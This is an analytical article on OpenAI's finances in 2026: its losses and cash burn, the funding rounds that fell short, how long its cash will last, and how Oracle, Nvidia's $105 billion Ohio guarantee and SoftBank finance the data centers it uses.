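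The size of OpenAI's loss depends on which costs one counts. An adjusted operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue, with some of those costs left out. The Wall Street Journal saw investor documents that put OpenAI's adjusted operating margin at -109%, meaning it lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that this comes to $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. The total loss grew even though the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 in the second quarter.

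The adjusted figure omits pay in shares, which cost $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's reporting. Including it gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion, the figure the Financial Times published in December. Paying employees in shares shrinks the stakes of OpenAI's owners but uses none of the company's cash.

Other costs affect OpenAI's operating loss and its cash balance at different times. If OpenAI pays $1 billion for chips that it will use for five years, it spends all the cash at once, but its operating loss rises by only $50 million a quarter because the cost is spread over those five years. Paying a cloud supplier in advance has a similar effect. The opposite happens when a customer buys a year's subscription, because OpenAI receives the cash before it can count most of it as revenue. Similarly,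 when a supplier waits for payment, OpenAI holds cash that it will soon have to pay out. Cash burn, which is the cash a company spends on operations and equipment beyond the cash it takes in, reflects all of these timing differences.

OpenAI's cash burn for the third quarter is not public, but the figures for the year allow a rough estimate. On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the company's finances, that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which leaves $41.3 billion for the other three, or an average of $13.8 billion a quarter. Its adjusted loss averaged $10.5 billion in the second and third quarters. Unless that loss nearly doubles in the fourth, OpenAI will have spent billions on things that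 have not yet appeared in its losses, most likely equipment and advance payments. Ehsan's *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned* (2026) attributes the overrun to infrastructure, tougher competition, a custom chip called Jalapeno and a forthcoming consumer device.

The $13.8 billion average burn is close to the $13.5 billion operating loss only by coincidence, since the loss includes $2.6 billion in non-cash expenses. Burn may have almost quadrupled between the first and third quarters, but readers can't conclude that from Ehsan's comparison of the first quarter's $3.7 billion burn with the third quarter's $13.5 billion loss. 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026) gives the same two figures and warns that the loss is not a cash figure.

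### The projection to 2030

The longest forecast comes from the July 2026 presentation that also contained the $856 billion compute and infrastructure total. OpenAI projected that it would burn $278 billion in cash from 2026 to the end of 2030, down from about $305 billion in its May projection. It expected annual revenue to grow from roughly $36 billion to $350 billion over the same period, Stan reports.

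OpenAI had reason to present a hopeful case, because the other side of the computing deal presumably wanted to know whether OpenAI could pay. Reuters could not immediately verify the figures (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI expects to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*).

OpenAI's projected burn of $278 billion averages $55.6 billion a year. At that rate, the $10 billion cut equals about two months of burn, the $11 billion OpenAI received in November equals a little under two and a half, and the full $20 billion equals just over four. The cut is 3.6% of the projected burn and 1.2% of the $856 billion for compute. The second percentage understates the cut's importance because OpenAI expects to pay for most of its compute out of revenue, leaving investors and lenders to cover only the burn.

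The projection has changed by far more than $10 billion, falling by $27 billion between May and July. OpenAI's forecast for 2026 then rose to $45 billion, from the $25 billion it gave in February. That $20 billion increase is as large as the entire reduced round, so even if OpenAI raises the full amount, the round will cover only this year's overrun.

It is unclear how much of the overrun the July projection already included. If OpenAI still expected to burn $25 billion in 2026 when it prepared the presentation, and its projections for later years have not changed, the five-year total is now close to $300 billion.

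### How many months the money covers

OpenAI's cash burn varies widely around the average from year to year. The company burned $8 billion in all of 2025, less than it now burns in a typical quarter. The table shows how long various sums would last at different burn rates. It includes the $19 billion gap between the original $30 billion target and the $11 billion received, because the shortfall is $10 billion only if OpenAI sells the rest of the reduced round. The last row assumes that the $278 billion total still holds and spreads what remains after 2027 evenly over three years.

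| Period used for the rate | Burn, as a yearly rate | $10 billion cut | $11 billion received | $19 billion gap so far | $20 billion target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | $14.8 billion | 8.1 months | 8.9 months | 15.4 months | 16.2 months |
| April to December 2026 | $55.1 billion | 2.2 months | 2.4 months | 4.1 months | 4.4 months |
| 2027 | $40 billion | 3.0 months | 3.3 months | 5.7 months | 6.0 months |
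| 2026 to 2030, average | $55.6 billion | 2.2 months | 2.4 months | 4.1 months | 4.3 months |
| 2028 to 2030, implied | $64.3 billion | 1.9 months | 2.1 months | 3.5 months | 3.7 months |

At every rate in the table from April 2026 onward, the $10 billion cut equals two or three months of cash burn. The simple average is a fair guide to the size of the shortfall, but not to when OpenAI would need the money, which depends on how much cash it already has.

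### The March round and the cash in hand

Most of OpenAI's cash comes from the $122 billion round of March 2026. OpenAI announced the first $110 billion in February, at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, GeekWire reported. Amazon promised $50 billion of that, and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each, according to the technology research firm ABI Research. Other investors brought the total to $122 billion. The March valuation of $852 billion is the $730 billion plus that total.

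Amazon and SoftBank agreed to pay their shares of the $122 billion in installments, so OpenAI did not receive the full amount at signing. Amazon also attached conditions to most of its money.

| Investor | Promised | Payment | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | Complete by 31 July 2026 | $35 billion depended on milestones or a share listing, though Amazon could pay sooner |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion on 1 April and $10 billion on 1 July; last $10 billion planned for 1 October | Fixed dates, which a listing could bring forward |
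| Nvidia | $30 billion | Unclear | Unclear |
| Others | About $12 billion | Unclear | Unclear |

When OpenAI announced Amazon's investment, it said that $15 billion would come first and the other $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". According to Amazon's filing, which Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes, Amazon had to buy the remaining shares once OpenAI met certain milestones or listed in the United States, whichever came first, and could buy them at any time before that.

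Amazon has since paid the full $50 billion, investing $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not gone public, so it must have met the milestones or Amazon must have decided to pay early. Amazon did not say which. OpenAI already has the cash, so a 2027 listing will not release any more of Amazon's investment.

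SoftBank's payments to OpenAI were due on set dates instead of depending on milestones. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) lists those dates. The company had already invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI since September 2024. It borrowed the full $10 billion for its April payment, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), and did the same in July. SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) shows that in July it still planned to pay the last $10 billion on 1 October, an installment as large as the cut to the autumn round.

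Nvidia's share is harder to trace. Claw Times (2026), an obscure site that deserves little weight, described it as chips and infrastructure instead of money and reported that OpenAI had received about $25 billion in total by late March. If that total is right, Nvidia cannot have paid $30 billion in cash by then. A contribution in chips would save OpenAI some spending later but would not add to its cash.

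OpenAI's balance at the end of September is only a partial check on whether Nvidia paid. Amazon and SoftBank had verifiably paid $70 billion by then. If OpenAI's burn in the second and third quarters roughly matched its adjusted losses, it had used about $25 billion since January, leaving $45 billion of that money. It needed another $55 billion to reach $100 billion. Nvidia's $30 billion, the other investors' $12 billion and SoftBank's last $10 billion would supply $52 billion. But OpenAI could also have started the year with $33 billion or more of its own and received nothing from Nvidia. For estimating how long the cash will last, the size of the balance matters more than its source.

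OpenAI had $100 billion in September and added $11 billion in November. Its fourth-quarter burn is probably between $14 billion and $20 billion. The lower figure assumes it spread the rest of the year's burn evenly, and the higher one assumes its burn matched its adjusted losses until September. That would leave between $91 billion and $97 billion at the end of 2026. Burning $40 billion in 2027 would reduce that to between $51 billion and $57 billion. At the $64.3 billion a year implied for 2028 to 2030, the money would run out in October or November 2028.

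Selling the other $9 billion of the reduced round would postpone that by less than two months, and the $10 billion that OpenAI cut would have added nearly two more. If the September balance did not include SoftBank's last tranche, OpenAI has about another two months. *OpenAI projects $278 billion in spending by 2030*, a summary on the news-digest site BriefTea, also says OpenAI will use up the March money by 2028.

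A company with contracts this large would not let its balance fall to zero, so OpenAI would need to raise money well before late 2028, probably in 2027, to keep suppliers and lenders dealing with it. It still has a year or more to do so, and on these figures a $10 billion shortfall would not force it to cancel a data center in 2027. This also explains why OpenAI could leave the round open instead of accepting whatever price would fill it.

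### Revenue and costs matter more than the round

All of this assumes that revenue grows as OpenAI expects, and small errors in that forecast would exceed the missing $10 billion. If 2030 revenue were about 2.9% below the planned $350 billion, the loss would equal the cut. If it were 10% below, OpenAI would take in $35 billion less in that year alone, which is more than it originally hoped to raise in the whole round.

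If revenue instead ran 10% below plan every year from 2027 through 2030, the shortfall would total about $85 billion. This assumes that planned revenue grows by a steady 49% a year, from the $105 billion OpenAI expects in 2027 to $350 billion in 2030.

The revenue plan for 2027 alone is demanding. OpenAI needs nearly $13 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 to reach $35 billion for the year. It would then have to grow by about 30% in each of the next four quarters to reach $105 billion for 2027. Its revenue grew 18% in the second quarter of 2026 and almost 50% in the third.

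| Growth in each quarter of 2027 | Revenue in 2027 | Below plan by |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $105 billion | – |
| 25% | $94 billion | $11 billion |
| 18% | $80 billion | $25 billion |

Growing by only 25% a quarter, an excellent rate for nearly any company, would reduce OpenAI's 2027 revenue by as much as it raised in November.

Not all lost revenue becomes extra cash burn, because OpenAI needs less compute to serve fewer customers and can hire more slowly or cancel projects. If it saved 50 cents for every dollar of lost revenue, a 10% revenue shortfall in 2030 would add $17.5 billion to its burn, still close to the $20 billion target. It would save less under take-or-pay contracts, because it would owe the same amount even if the chips sat idle.

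Costs are as uncertain as revenue, and in 2026 they caused the larger error. OpenAI's revenue forecast for the year is about 16% above an earlier one, according to 金融界, which works out to some $5 billion of extra income. Its burn forecast nevertheless rose by $20 billion. Together these imply that OpenAI will spend around $25 billion more than it planned early in the year. (The July presentation had revenue at about $36 billion, so the latest forecast is slightly lower than that one.)

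The third quarter shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion from the second quarter, but costs excluding stock-based pay rose by $4.1 billion, or $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. For 2027, OpenAI forecasts $70 billion of additional revenue and a cash burn that is $5 billion lower, which implies spending will grow by only 93 cents for each extra dollar. If the ratio stayed at $1.24, OpenAI would burn about $62 billion in 2027 instead of $40 billion. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single quarter and applies an accounting measure to a cash forecast. But the plan depends on OpenAI controlling its costs better than it did this year, and failing to do so could use up more than the whole $20 billion.

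### The failed sale as a signal

The $10 billion looks minor beside these sums, but a pessimist would care more about why OpenAI couldn't raise it. Landymore (2026) points out in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that since ChatGPT's release, OpenAI had seldom had trouble raising even more than it sought. If investors have become reluctant at $20 billion, a much larger sale may fail.

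OpenAI needs much larger sales. If the $278 billion projection holds, it will burn around $250 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030. The September balance and the November money cover $111 billion of that, leaving about $140 billion to raise, before any reserve. The autumn cut is 7% of this amount. Even with the full $30 billion originally planned, OpenAI would still have had to raise around $120 billion.

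A lower price for those later sales could cost OpenAI's owners more than the $10 billion shortfall. If OpenAI raised the entire $140 billion by selling shares, it would sell 10.1% of the company at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, but 12.3% at $1 trillion. The additional 2.2% would be worth about $25 billion at the lower price. OpenAI will probably borrow part of the money, which would reduce this cost, but lenders will also look at how readily investors buy its shares.

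However, one disappointing round is weak evidence about what investors will do in 2027 or 2028, when they will be able to see whether revenue has tripled. AI shares were falling, as Landymore acknowledges, and OpenAI, with $100 billion in the bank, had little need to accept a poor price.

The makeup of the March round, OpenAI's largest, is more worrying. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of the $122 billion, or 90%. Amazon and Nvidia earn money from OpenAI's computing, and SoftBank borrowed for at least two of its three payments. Everyone else put in about $12 billion, close to the $11 billion that OpenAI collected in November from a group that included SoftBank. Ordinary investors may never have been willing to supply much more than that, so the autumn result may not reflect a collapse in their demand. The $140 billion that OpenAI still has to find is more than ten times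 what investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank contributed to either round.

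## How suppliers and lenders pay for the data centers OpenAI uses

OpenAI's forecast of its compute costs to 2030 rose by about $256 billion between February and July 2026, but its forecast of cash burn for the same years fell by $27 billion between May and July. The forecasts can move in opposite directions because other companies pay for most of the construction and recover the money from OpenAI later. Little of the $10 billion that OpenAI cut from its round would have gone directly into buildings, but the builders still care about the round, mainly because they borrow against OpenAI's promise to pay rent.

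### Why the bill can rise while cash burn falls

Construction usually starts with a contract in which OpenAI agrees to rent capacity that doesn't exist yet. The supplier uses the contract to borrow from banks and bond investors against the expected rent, and spends the loan on land, power equipment, buildings and chips. When the capacity is ready, OpenAI starts paying rent, which the supplier uses to repay its lenders with interest. Under its lease on a large campus in Ohio, for example, OpenAI owes rent only once the developer has finished the capacity, according to 腾讯科技's *黄仁勋、奥特曼、孙正义“抱团20年”*, a Chinese report on the deal.

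To see the effect on OpenAI's cash, suppose one gigawatt costs $50 billion, takes all of 2027 and 2028 to build, and opens in January 2029. OpenAI could pay for it during construction, or a supplier could borrow the $50 billion at 7% and recover it from OpenAI in five equal year-end payments from 2029 to 2033.

| OpenAI's choice | Paid by the end of 2030 | Paid after 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
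| Buy 1 gigawatt | $50 billion | – | $50 billion |
| Rent 1 gigawatt | $24 billion | $37 billion | $61 billion |
| Rent 2 gigawatts | $49 billion | $73 billion | $122 billion |

OpenAI would more than double its total bill by renting two gigawatts instead of buying one, but it would still burn slightly less cash by the end of 2030. The example leaves out electricity, the supplier's profit and interest during construction. Even so, its rent of $12.2 million a year per megawatt is within the range Cape Fear Advisors found in five-year contracts.

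But the example does not fully explain OpenAI's forecasts. The February and July compute totals both stop at 2030. Delaying payments past that year should therefore have lowered the July total, unless OpenAI had begun to include construction that its partners pay for. The broader July label suggests that it had. Higher expected revenue would also reduce the cash burn, whoever paid for the buildings.

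### How a weak funding round reaches a building site

Lenders to OpenAI's data center landlords want to know whether OpenAI will still be paying rent many years from now. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, which many bond investors require. Nvidia writes in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that the leading AI labs are "growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support".

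At the projected burn rate, OpenAI's cash would last only until the autumn of 2028, but its lease at the Ohio campus, which is due to open in phases from 2028, runs for 20 years. Lenders to such a project are therefore relying on OpenAI to raise far more money, partly from the kind of investors who hesitated in October. That is why lenders can learn more from those investors' refusals than from the $10 billion shortfall.

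A worried lender can charge more interest, require a richer company to guarantee the debt, or lend a smaller share of the cost and leave the developer to find the rest. The table shows how the interest rate alone changes the yearly rent needed to repay each $10 billion borrowed. These figures are for a supplier that repays loans for chips over five years, because chips soon become outdated, and loans for buildings over twenty.

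| Interest rate | Yearly rent on chips | Yearly rent on buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $2.44 billion | $0.94 billion |
| 8% | $2.50 billion | $1.02 billion |
| 9% | $2.57 billion | $1.10 billion |

A two-percentage-point increase in a supplier's borrowing rate adds 5% to the rent on chips and 16% to the rent on buildings. The supplier bears that increase if OpenAI has already signed at a fixed price, but can pass it on in a new contract. A loss of confidence in OpenAI should therefore raise the price of new deals first. It would threaten existing deals only if a supplier could no longer borrow at an acceptable rate.

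The Financial Times reported OpenAI's lower target on Friday 30 October. The following Monday, Oracle, the supplier with the largest OpenAI contract, began selling about $20 billion of shares and bonds, and it raised the full amount.

### Oracle's fundraising

Investors had doubted Oracle's finances for months. In the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, Oracle spent $55.7 billion on buildings and equipment, 162% more than the year before, and its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion, the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 reported in *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026). This spending worried investors in June even though Oracle's results beat expectations, Wheatley reported in *Oracle's AI investments spook investors despite impressive earnings and revenue beats* (2026). By the day before its investor day on 28 October, Oracle's shares had fallen about 60% since its investor event a year earlier.

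At the investor day, Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new capital for its fiscal years 2027 to 2030, half in shares and half in debt, apart from refinancing existing loans. Hilary Maxson, Oracle's chief financial officer, called this the "final amount" for the investment cycle. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028. It forecasts positive free cash flow in the second half of fiscal 2028 (December 2027 to May 2028) and at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029, when analysts had expected negative free cash flow.

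Oracle's shares were up 14% at one point that day and closed almost 11% higher (Dina, 2026, *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*). Oracle left its long-term revenue and profit targets unchanged, so the shares probably rose more because the cap and the cash forecast relieved investors than because they hoped for faster growth.

Oracle sold 86.2 million shares at $116 each and, after costs, received about $9.9 billion from the shares and $10.0 billion from the bonds, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). Because its share price had fallen so far, it probably had to issue more than twice as many shares as it would have needed a year earlier. The bonds mature between 2029 and 2046 and pay 7% to 8.65% interest, which will cost Oracle $700 million to $865 million a year.

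Oracle had already sold $20 billion of shares by the end of August, and the November sale completed the $40 billion it planned to raise in fiscal 2027, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026), a Russian trade report.

Even $40 billion wouldn't cover Oracle's spending for the whole year. 财联社 cites press reports that Oracle's management expects capital spending of $90 billion to $95 billion in fiscal 2027. Oracle's operations produced about $32 billion of cash in fiscal 2026 (its capital spending minus its free cash flow deficit). If they produced the same again, Oracle would need another $58 billion to $63 billion, which is $18 billion to $23 billion more than the $40 billion.

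Part of the gap should close as new data centers start to earn money, and customers' prepayments will close more of it. The rest depends on customers who bring their own chips and on vendor financing, which is credit from Oracle's suppliers. For example, a chip supplier might deliver racks now and accept payment over several years, so Oracle could collect rent on the chips before it finished paying for them.

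On Friday 20 November, Oracle announced that it had raised all the money it needed to carry out the OpenAI contract. It said that the financing plan from the investor day, including the vendor financing, was in place, and that any further talks with vendors were "just additional options". It also said that media reports to the contrary would be wrong, without naming any. Oracle posted the statement one minute after the stock market closed (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*), and its shares rose as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading.

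The share and bond sales support Oracle's claim because Oracle has already received the money. But it gave no amount for the vendor financing and named no vendor, so outsiders have to trust that the financing is large enough and that vendors can't easily withdraw it.

Oracle's forecasts depend heavily on OpenAI's ability to pay, but its statement is only about whether Oracle can build what it promised. In the earlier example of how the $300 billion contract might work, OpenAI owes Oracle $30 billion in fiscal 2028 and $60 billion in fiscal 2029. OpenAI's large payments would therefore begin in the same year that Oracle expects its cash flow to turn positive. Oracle is aiming for $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029, half of what OpenAI would owe that year. If OpenAI paid only half its bill, Oracle could lose that entire $30 billion, less whatever it saved on electricity or earned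 by renting the idle chips to someone else.

The cap on new capital also limits what Oracle can do for OpenAI next. Oracle has raised the money for the existing contract, but it has told shareholders that it won't sell more shares or add debt for this investment cycle. It could sign another large contract with OpenAI without doing either if vendors or OpenAI supplied the cash up front. According to ServerNews, most of the contracts Oracle added in its latest quarter already work this way, and one with OpenAI would raise OpenAI's cash burn years earlier than the existing contract does.

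### Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus

Oracle can borrow in its own name, but SB Energy, the SoftBank-controlled developer of OpenAI's Ohio campus, needed help from Nvidia. On 26 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might provide a backstop, a promise to cover someone else's debt or rent, for about $250 billion of financing. The financing would cover OpenAI's lease and some construction costs but not chips, which could raise the project's price to over $500 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). Nvidia was discussing a separate deal to finance $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases.

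Nvidia's investors disliked the idea. Its shares fell 4.5% the next morning, and the news unsettled the market for insurance against a default on Nvidia's bonds, as Axios reported in *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). On 10 August Nvidia announced preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to mobilize more than $500 billion of outside capital for AI infrastructure. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) quotes Alan Howard, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who thought Nvidia had been "sticking their neck out a bit too far" and that turning to Wall Street made its risk easier to accept.

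On 17 August Nvidia signed a smaller guarantee, limited to $105 billion. It covers the first 4.25 gigawatts of a campus planned to supply its computers with 8 gigawatts of power. The 10-gigawatt figure in earlier reports is the generating capacity that SoftBank and SB Energy plan to build for the campus. Nvidia can choose to support the remaining 3.75 gigawatts later (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*).

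Roughly $117 billion of the $145 billion cut came from covering a smaller site, and the other $28 billion came from less support per gigawatt. At the ratio discussed in July, support for 4.25 gigawatts would have come to about $133 billion. If Nvidia later supported the whole campus on the August terms, the limit on its support would rise to almost $200 billion.

State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) describes how the guarantee works, based on Nvidia's regulatory filing. It applies if OpenAI fails to pay its rent, or becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease. SB Energy then looks for another tenant or a buyer. Each lease has a guaranteed minimum value, and if the replacement lease or sale brings in less, Nvidia pays the difference. For example, if the minimum for one building were $10 billion and a new tenant's lease were worth $7 billion, Nvidia would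 owe $3 billion.

*Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) describes Nvidia's support as a guarantee of the buildings' value, while the State of AI headline describes it as a guarantee of rent. Nvidia says its support is limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments" plus a commitment on the site's remaining value. The label may not matter much to SB Energy's lenders, because Nvidia, which reported $115.8 billion of revenue in its latest quarter, is backing a tenant that loses money.

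Nvidia's obligation lasts up to 20 years from the start of each lease, but it ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating or terminates the lease under the lease's terms. Because a satisfactory rating would end the obligation, State of AI calls the guarantee a substitute for a credit rating. That seems right, since a better rating for OpenAI would not resolve concerns about the value of land in Ohio.

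Such a guarantee can be very valuable even if Nvidia never pays anything under it. Suppose it let SB Energy borrow $100 billion for buildings over 20 years at 7% instead of 9%. Yearly repayments would fall from about $11 billion to $9.4 billion, saving some $30 billion in total. These rates are hypothetical, since SB Energy has yet to arrange most of its debt, but they show why OpenAI and SB Energy, its landlord, would want Nvidia's guarantee. In return, Nvidia becomes the site's exclusive supplier of computing systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia estimates the cost of each generation of systems installed there at $150 billion to $200 billion.

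Those chips need separate financing, because Nvidia's August agreement covers land, power and buildings but not the $350 billion chip deal that the Wall Street Journal described in July. The group of Wall Street firms may supply some of that money. According to State of AI, Bank of America's Vivek Arya saw their involvement as a move away from vendor financing, while traders at Wells Fargo thought Nvidia would still be part of the financing. The guarantee a week later supported the traders' view.

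The most Nvidia could owe under its guarantees to customers' landlords was $3.5 billion in the spring of 2026. By 25 October it had risen to $118 billion, including $105 billion for OpenAI's projects, and Nvidia had paid nothing, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The lack of payments is weak evidence of low risk, because the Ohio guarantee takes effect only as buildings open between 2028 and 2030. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that the company would be selective about further financing. OpenAI may not be able to count on a similar guarantee for its next campus.

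### SoftBank as shareholder and landlord

SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build, own and operate the Ohio campus, so it has to raise the money for construction. Nvidia's guarantee makes that money easier to borrow. According to Nvidia (2026), SoftBank and SB Energy will also build at least 10 gigawatts of power generation and spend at least $4.2 billion on the regional grid.

The financing was still incomplete in August. People familiar with the plan told Reuters, in a story carried by Euronext, that SB Energy would first determine how much equity the project needed. The equity might come from a share listing of SB Energy and from SoftBank directly. SB Energy would then raise debt, probably through project-finance loans (which lenders expect a single project's income to repay) and possibly through bonds. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) reports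 that Nvidia agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, months after OpenAI and SoftBank had together invested $1 billion. The combined $2.5 billion is very small relative to the project, at about 1% of the $250 billion that Nvidia considered guaranteeing in July.

SoftBank is exposed to OpenAI in two ways. It borrowed $20 billion to pay for the April and July installments of its investment in OpenAI, and through SB Energy it depends on rent from OpenAI. If investors lost confidence in OpenAI, SoftBank's OpenAI shares would lose value just as SB Energy's lenders began asking for more equity. SoftBank would then have to borrow more against assets that had fallen in value, or leave SB Energy to raise the money elsewhere.

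The autumn round did not bring SoftBank to that point, because it raised the paper value of SoftBank's OpenAI shares. To get cash for construction from those shares, SoftBank would have to sell them or borrow against them, and the weak demand for new shares in November suggests that a large sale would be difficult.

### The circular-financing criticism

Critics call arrangements like these circular. Constantin (2026) reported the objection in July in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, and critics raised it again when Nvidia signed the Ohio deal. Hong (2026) connects it to a fear that Nvidia is creating artificial demand for its own chips in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*. Some parts of the argument have stronger evidence than others.

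Some suppliers do give OpenAI money or credit. Amazon paid $50 billion for OpenAI shares in 2026, Nvidia promised to buy $30 billion worth, and AMD granted OpenAI warrants for AMD shares. Nvidia's earlier plan to invest up to $100 billion came closest to a circular arrangement, in which a supplier's money returns to it as payment for its products. Fortune's *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal 'still' isn't* (2025) reported that the plan was still unsigned in December 2025. The $30 billion share purchase later replaced it.

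Critics also point out that OpenAI spends heavily with the same companies. This is to be expected, since computing is OpenAI's main cost and few companies can provide it at this scale.

They conclude from these facts that suppliers' sales to OpenAI overstate the real demand for AI. The strength of that conclusion depends on how much of OpenAI's spending its suppliers fund. Nvidia estimates that OpenAI's existing and possible deployments could be worth about $600 billion to it through 2030. Its $30 billion investment is 5% of that, so others would have to pay for nearly all of those chips. Amazon's $50 billion is 36% of the $138 billion OpenAI has agreed to spend with Amazon, enough to cover the average annual bill for almost three years. These figures suggest that the complaint about inflated sales applies better to Amazon than to Nvidia, although most of the public argument is about Nvidia.

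OpenAI's accounts allow a broader but rougher estimate of how much its suppliers fund its spending. In the third quarter, customers paid OpenAI $10 billion toward about $20.9 billion of costs, excluding stock-based pay. Investors covered the remaining 52%. Amazon and Nvidia promised 66% of the March round, so if that round is typical of the money OpenAI is now using, its suppliers covered about a third of its costs. This estimate counts Nvidia's promise as cash, which may be wrong, and ignores money OpenAI already had. If suppliers covered a third of OpenAI's costs, their sales are a poor guide to what the public will pay for AI, but that share is far too small to support the claim that the demand is mostly invented.

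The critics' most persuasive point is that when a supplier invests in its customer, sells to it and guarantees its rent, it can lose on all three at once if the customer gets into trouble. If OpenAI did, Nvidia would lose a large buyer, its shares in OpenAI would fall in value, and SB Energy could ask Nvidia to make up the lost value of the Ohio leases. This risk exists even if every sale is real.

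Nvidia denies that the Ohio deal is circular, saying "OpenAI will pay the lease." It also argues that the site would keep its value without OpenAI because many kinds of customers use Nvidia's systems. A cloud company, a government or another AI lab could take over the capacity, Nvidia says, and new chips could replace old ones over 20 years. Nvidia compares the guarantee to its practice of securing scarce components before it needs them.

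State of AI calls the statement about the lease true but irrelevant, because the dispute is over whose credit made the lease possible. OpenAI has also promised to repay Nvidia for anything Nvidia pays under the guarantee, but that promise offers little protection because Nvidia would have to pay only after OpenAI had failed to pay its rent.

The argument about reuse is much better, but it would depend on why OpenAI stopped paying. Nvidia's case is strongest if OpenAI lost customers to Anthropic or Google, because those companies would need more computing capacity and one of them might want a finished campus. If demand for AI fell everywhere, SB Energy would have to find a tenant for several gigawatts in rural Ohio when few companies needed the capacity. State of AI concentrates on this second case and notes that nobody has had to re-let a purpose-built AI campus of this size. The guarantee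 is therefore a reasonable risk if only OpenAI fails, but a dangerous one in a general slump, when Nvidia's chip sales would also be falling.

The smaller autumn round makes OpenAI slightly more dependent on its suppliers for financing. Coatue, Founders Fund and Sequoia sell no computing capacity, so their money would have reduced the part of OpenAI's spending that its suppliers finance. However, some of the round's funding was also linked to computing capacity, because the deal with the Emirati funds was to include an option for OpenAI to lease capacity in their region.

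### The price and supply of data-center debt

Debt for AI data centers has grown so much that credit analysts now separate it from other borrowing when they study new debt and its performance, according to The Information's *AI Data Center Debt Is Showing Up Everywhere*. OpenAI's suppliers must compete with many other borrowers for this financing. A Wall Street Journal analysis of nine large technology companies, cited by 腾讯科技, found almost $3 trillion of AI-related commitments that do not yet appear on their balance sheets, mostly for chips and long data-center leases. That is about three times the companies' existing lease liabilities and long-term debt combined. The companies will pay for some of these commitments from profits, but their landlords will first have to borrow much of the money to build the data centers.

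The available funding also looks large, though less certain than the headline figures suggest. Nvidia and its financial partners hope to mobilize $500 billion, but the plan is based on memoranda, which are closer to OpenAI's old letter of intent with Nvidia than to a loan.

Oracle's November bonds give the clearest public indication of what it costs to borrow for these data centers. Oracle had to offer at least 7% on $10 billion of debt, even though it ranks keeping its investment-grade rating among its financial priorities. That rate partly reflects general interest rates and Oracle's own debts and spending. It probably also reflects investors' opinion of OpenAI, given how much of Oracle's backlog appears to come from OpenAI, but that effect can't be isolated from the bonds alone. A developer that depended on OpenAI's rent and had no guarantor would presumably have to pay a higher rate than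 Oracle.

In both Texas and Ohio, lenders have been able to rely on a company other than OpenAI. Oracle's bondholders have a claim on Oracle whatever OpenAI does, and SB Energy's lenders will benefit from Nvidia's guarantee. OpenAI's expansion therefore depends on how much of their own credit its suppliers are willing to commit. This autumn Oracle promised its shareholders that it would limit that commitment, and Nvidia had already cut the guarantee it was considering by more than half.

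## Other ways OpenAI can raise money, including a 2027 share listing

If its July cash-burn projection holds, OpenAI still needs to raise about $140 billion by the end of 2030. It can sell shares to the public, sell more privately, or borrow. Its private options look small compared with that sum, so the plan depends heavily on a stock market listing that OpenAI has already postponed once.

| Source | Plausible amount | Timing | Cost to OpenAI | Who bears most of the risk |
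|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share listing | $60 billion to $100 billion | First half of 2027 | 4.6% to 7.4% of the company at $1.25 trillion, plus fees | Buyers of the new shares |
| Rest of the autumn round | Up to $9 billion | Open now | 0.7% of the company | Private funds and, in SoftBank's case, its lenders |
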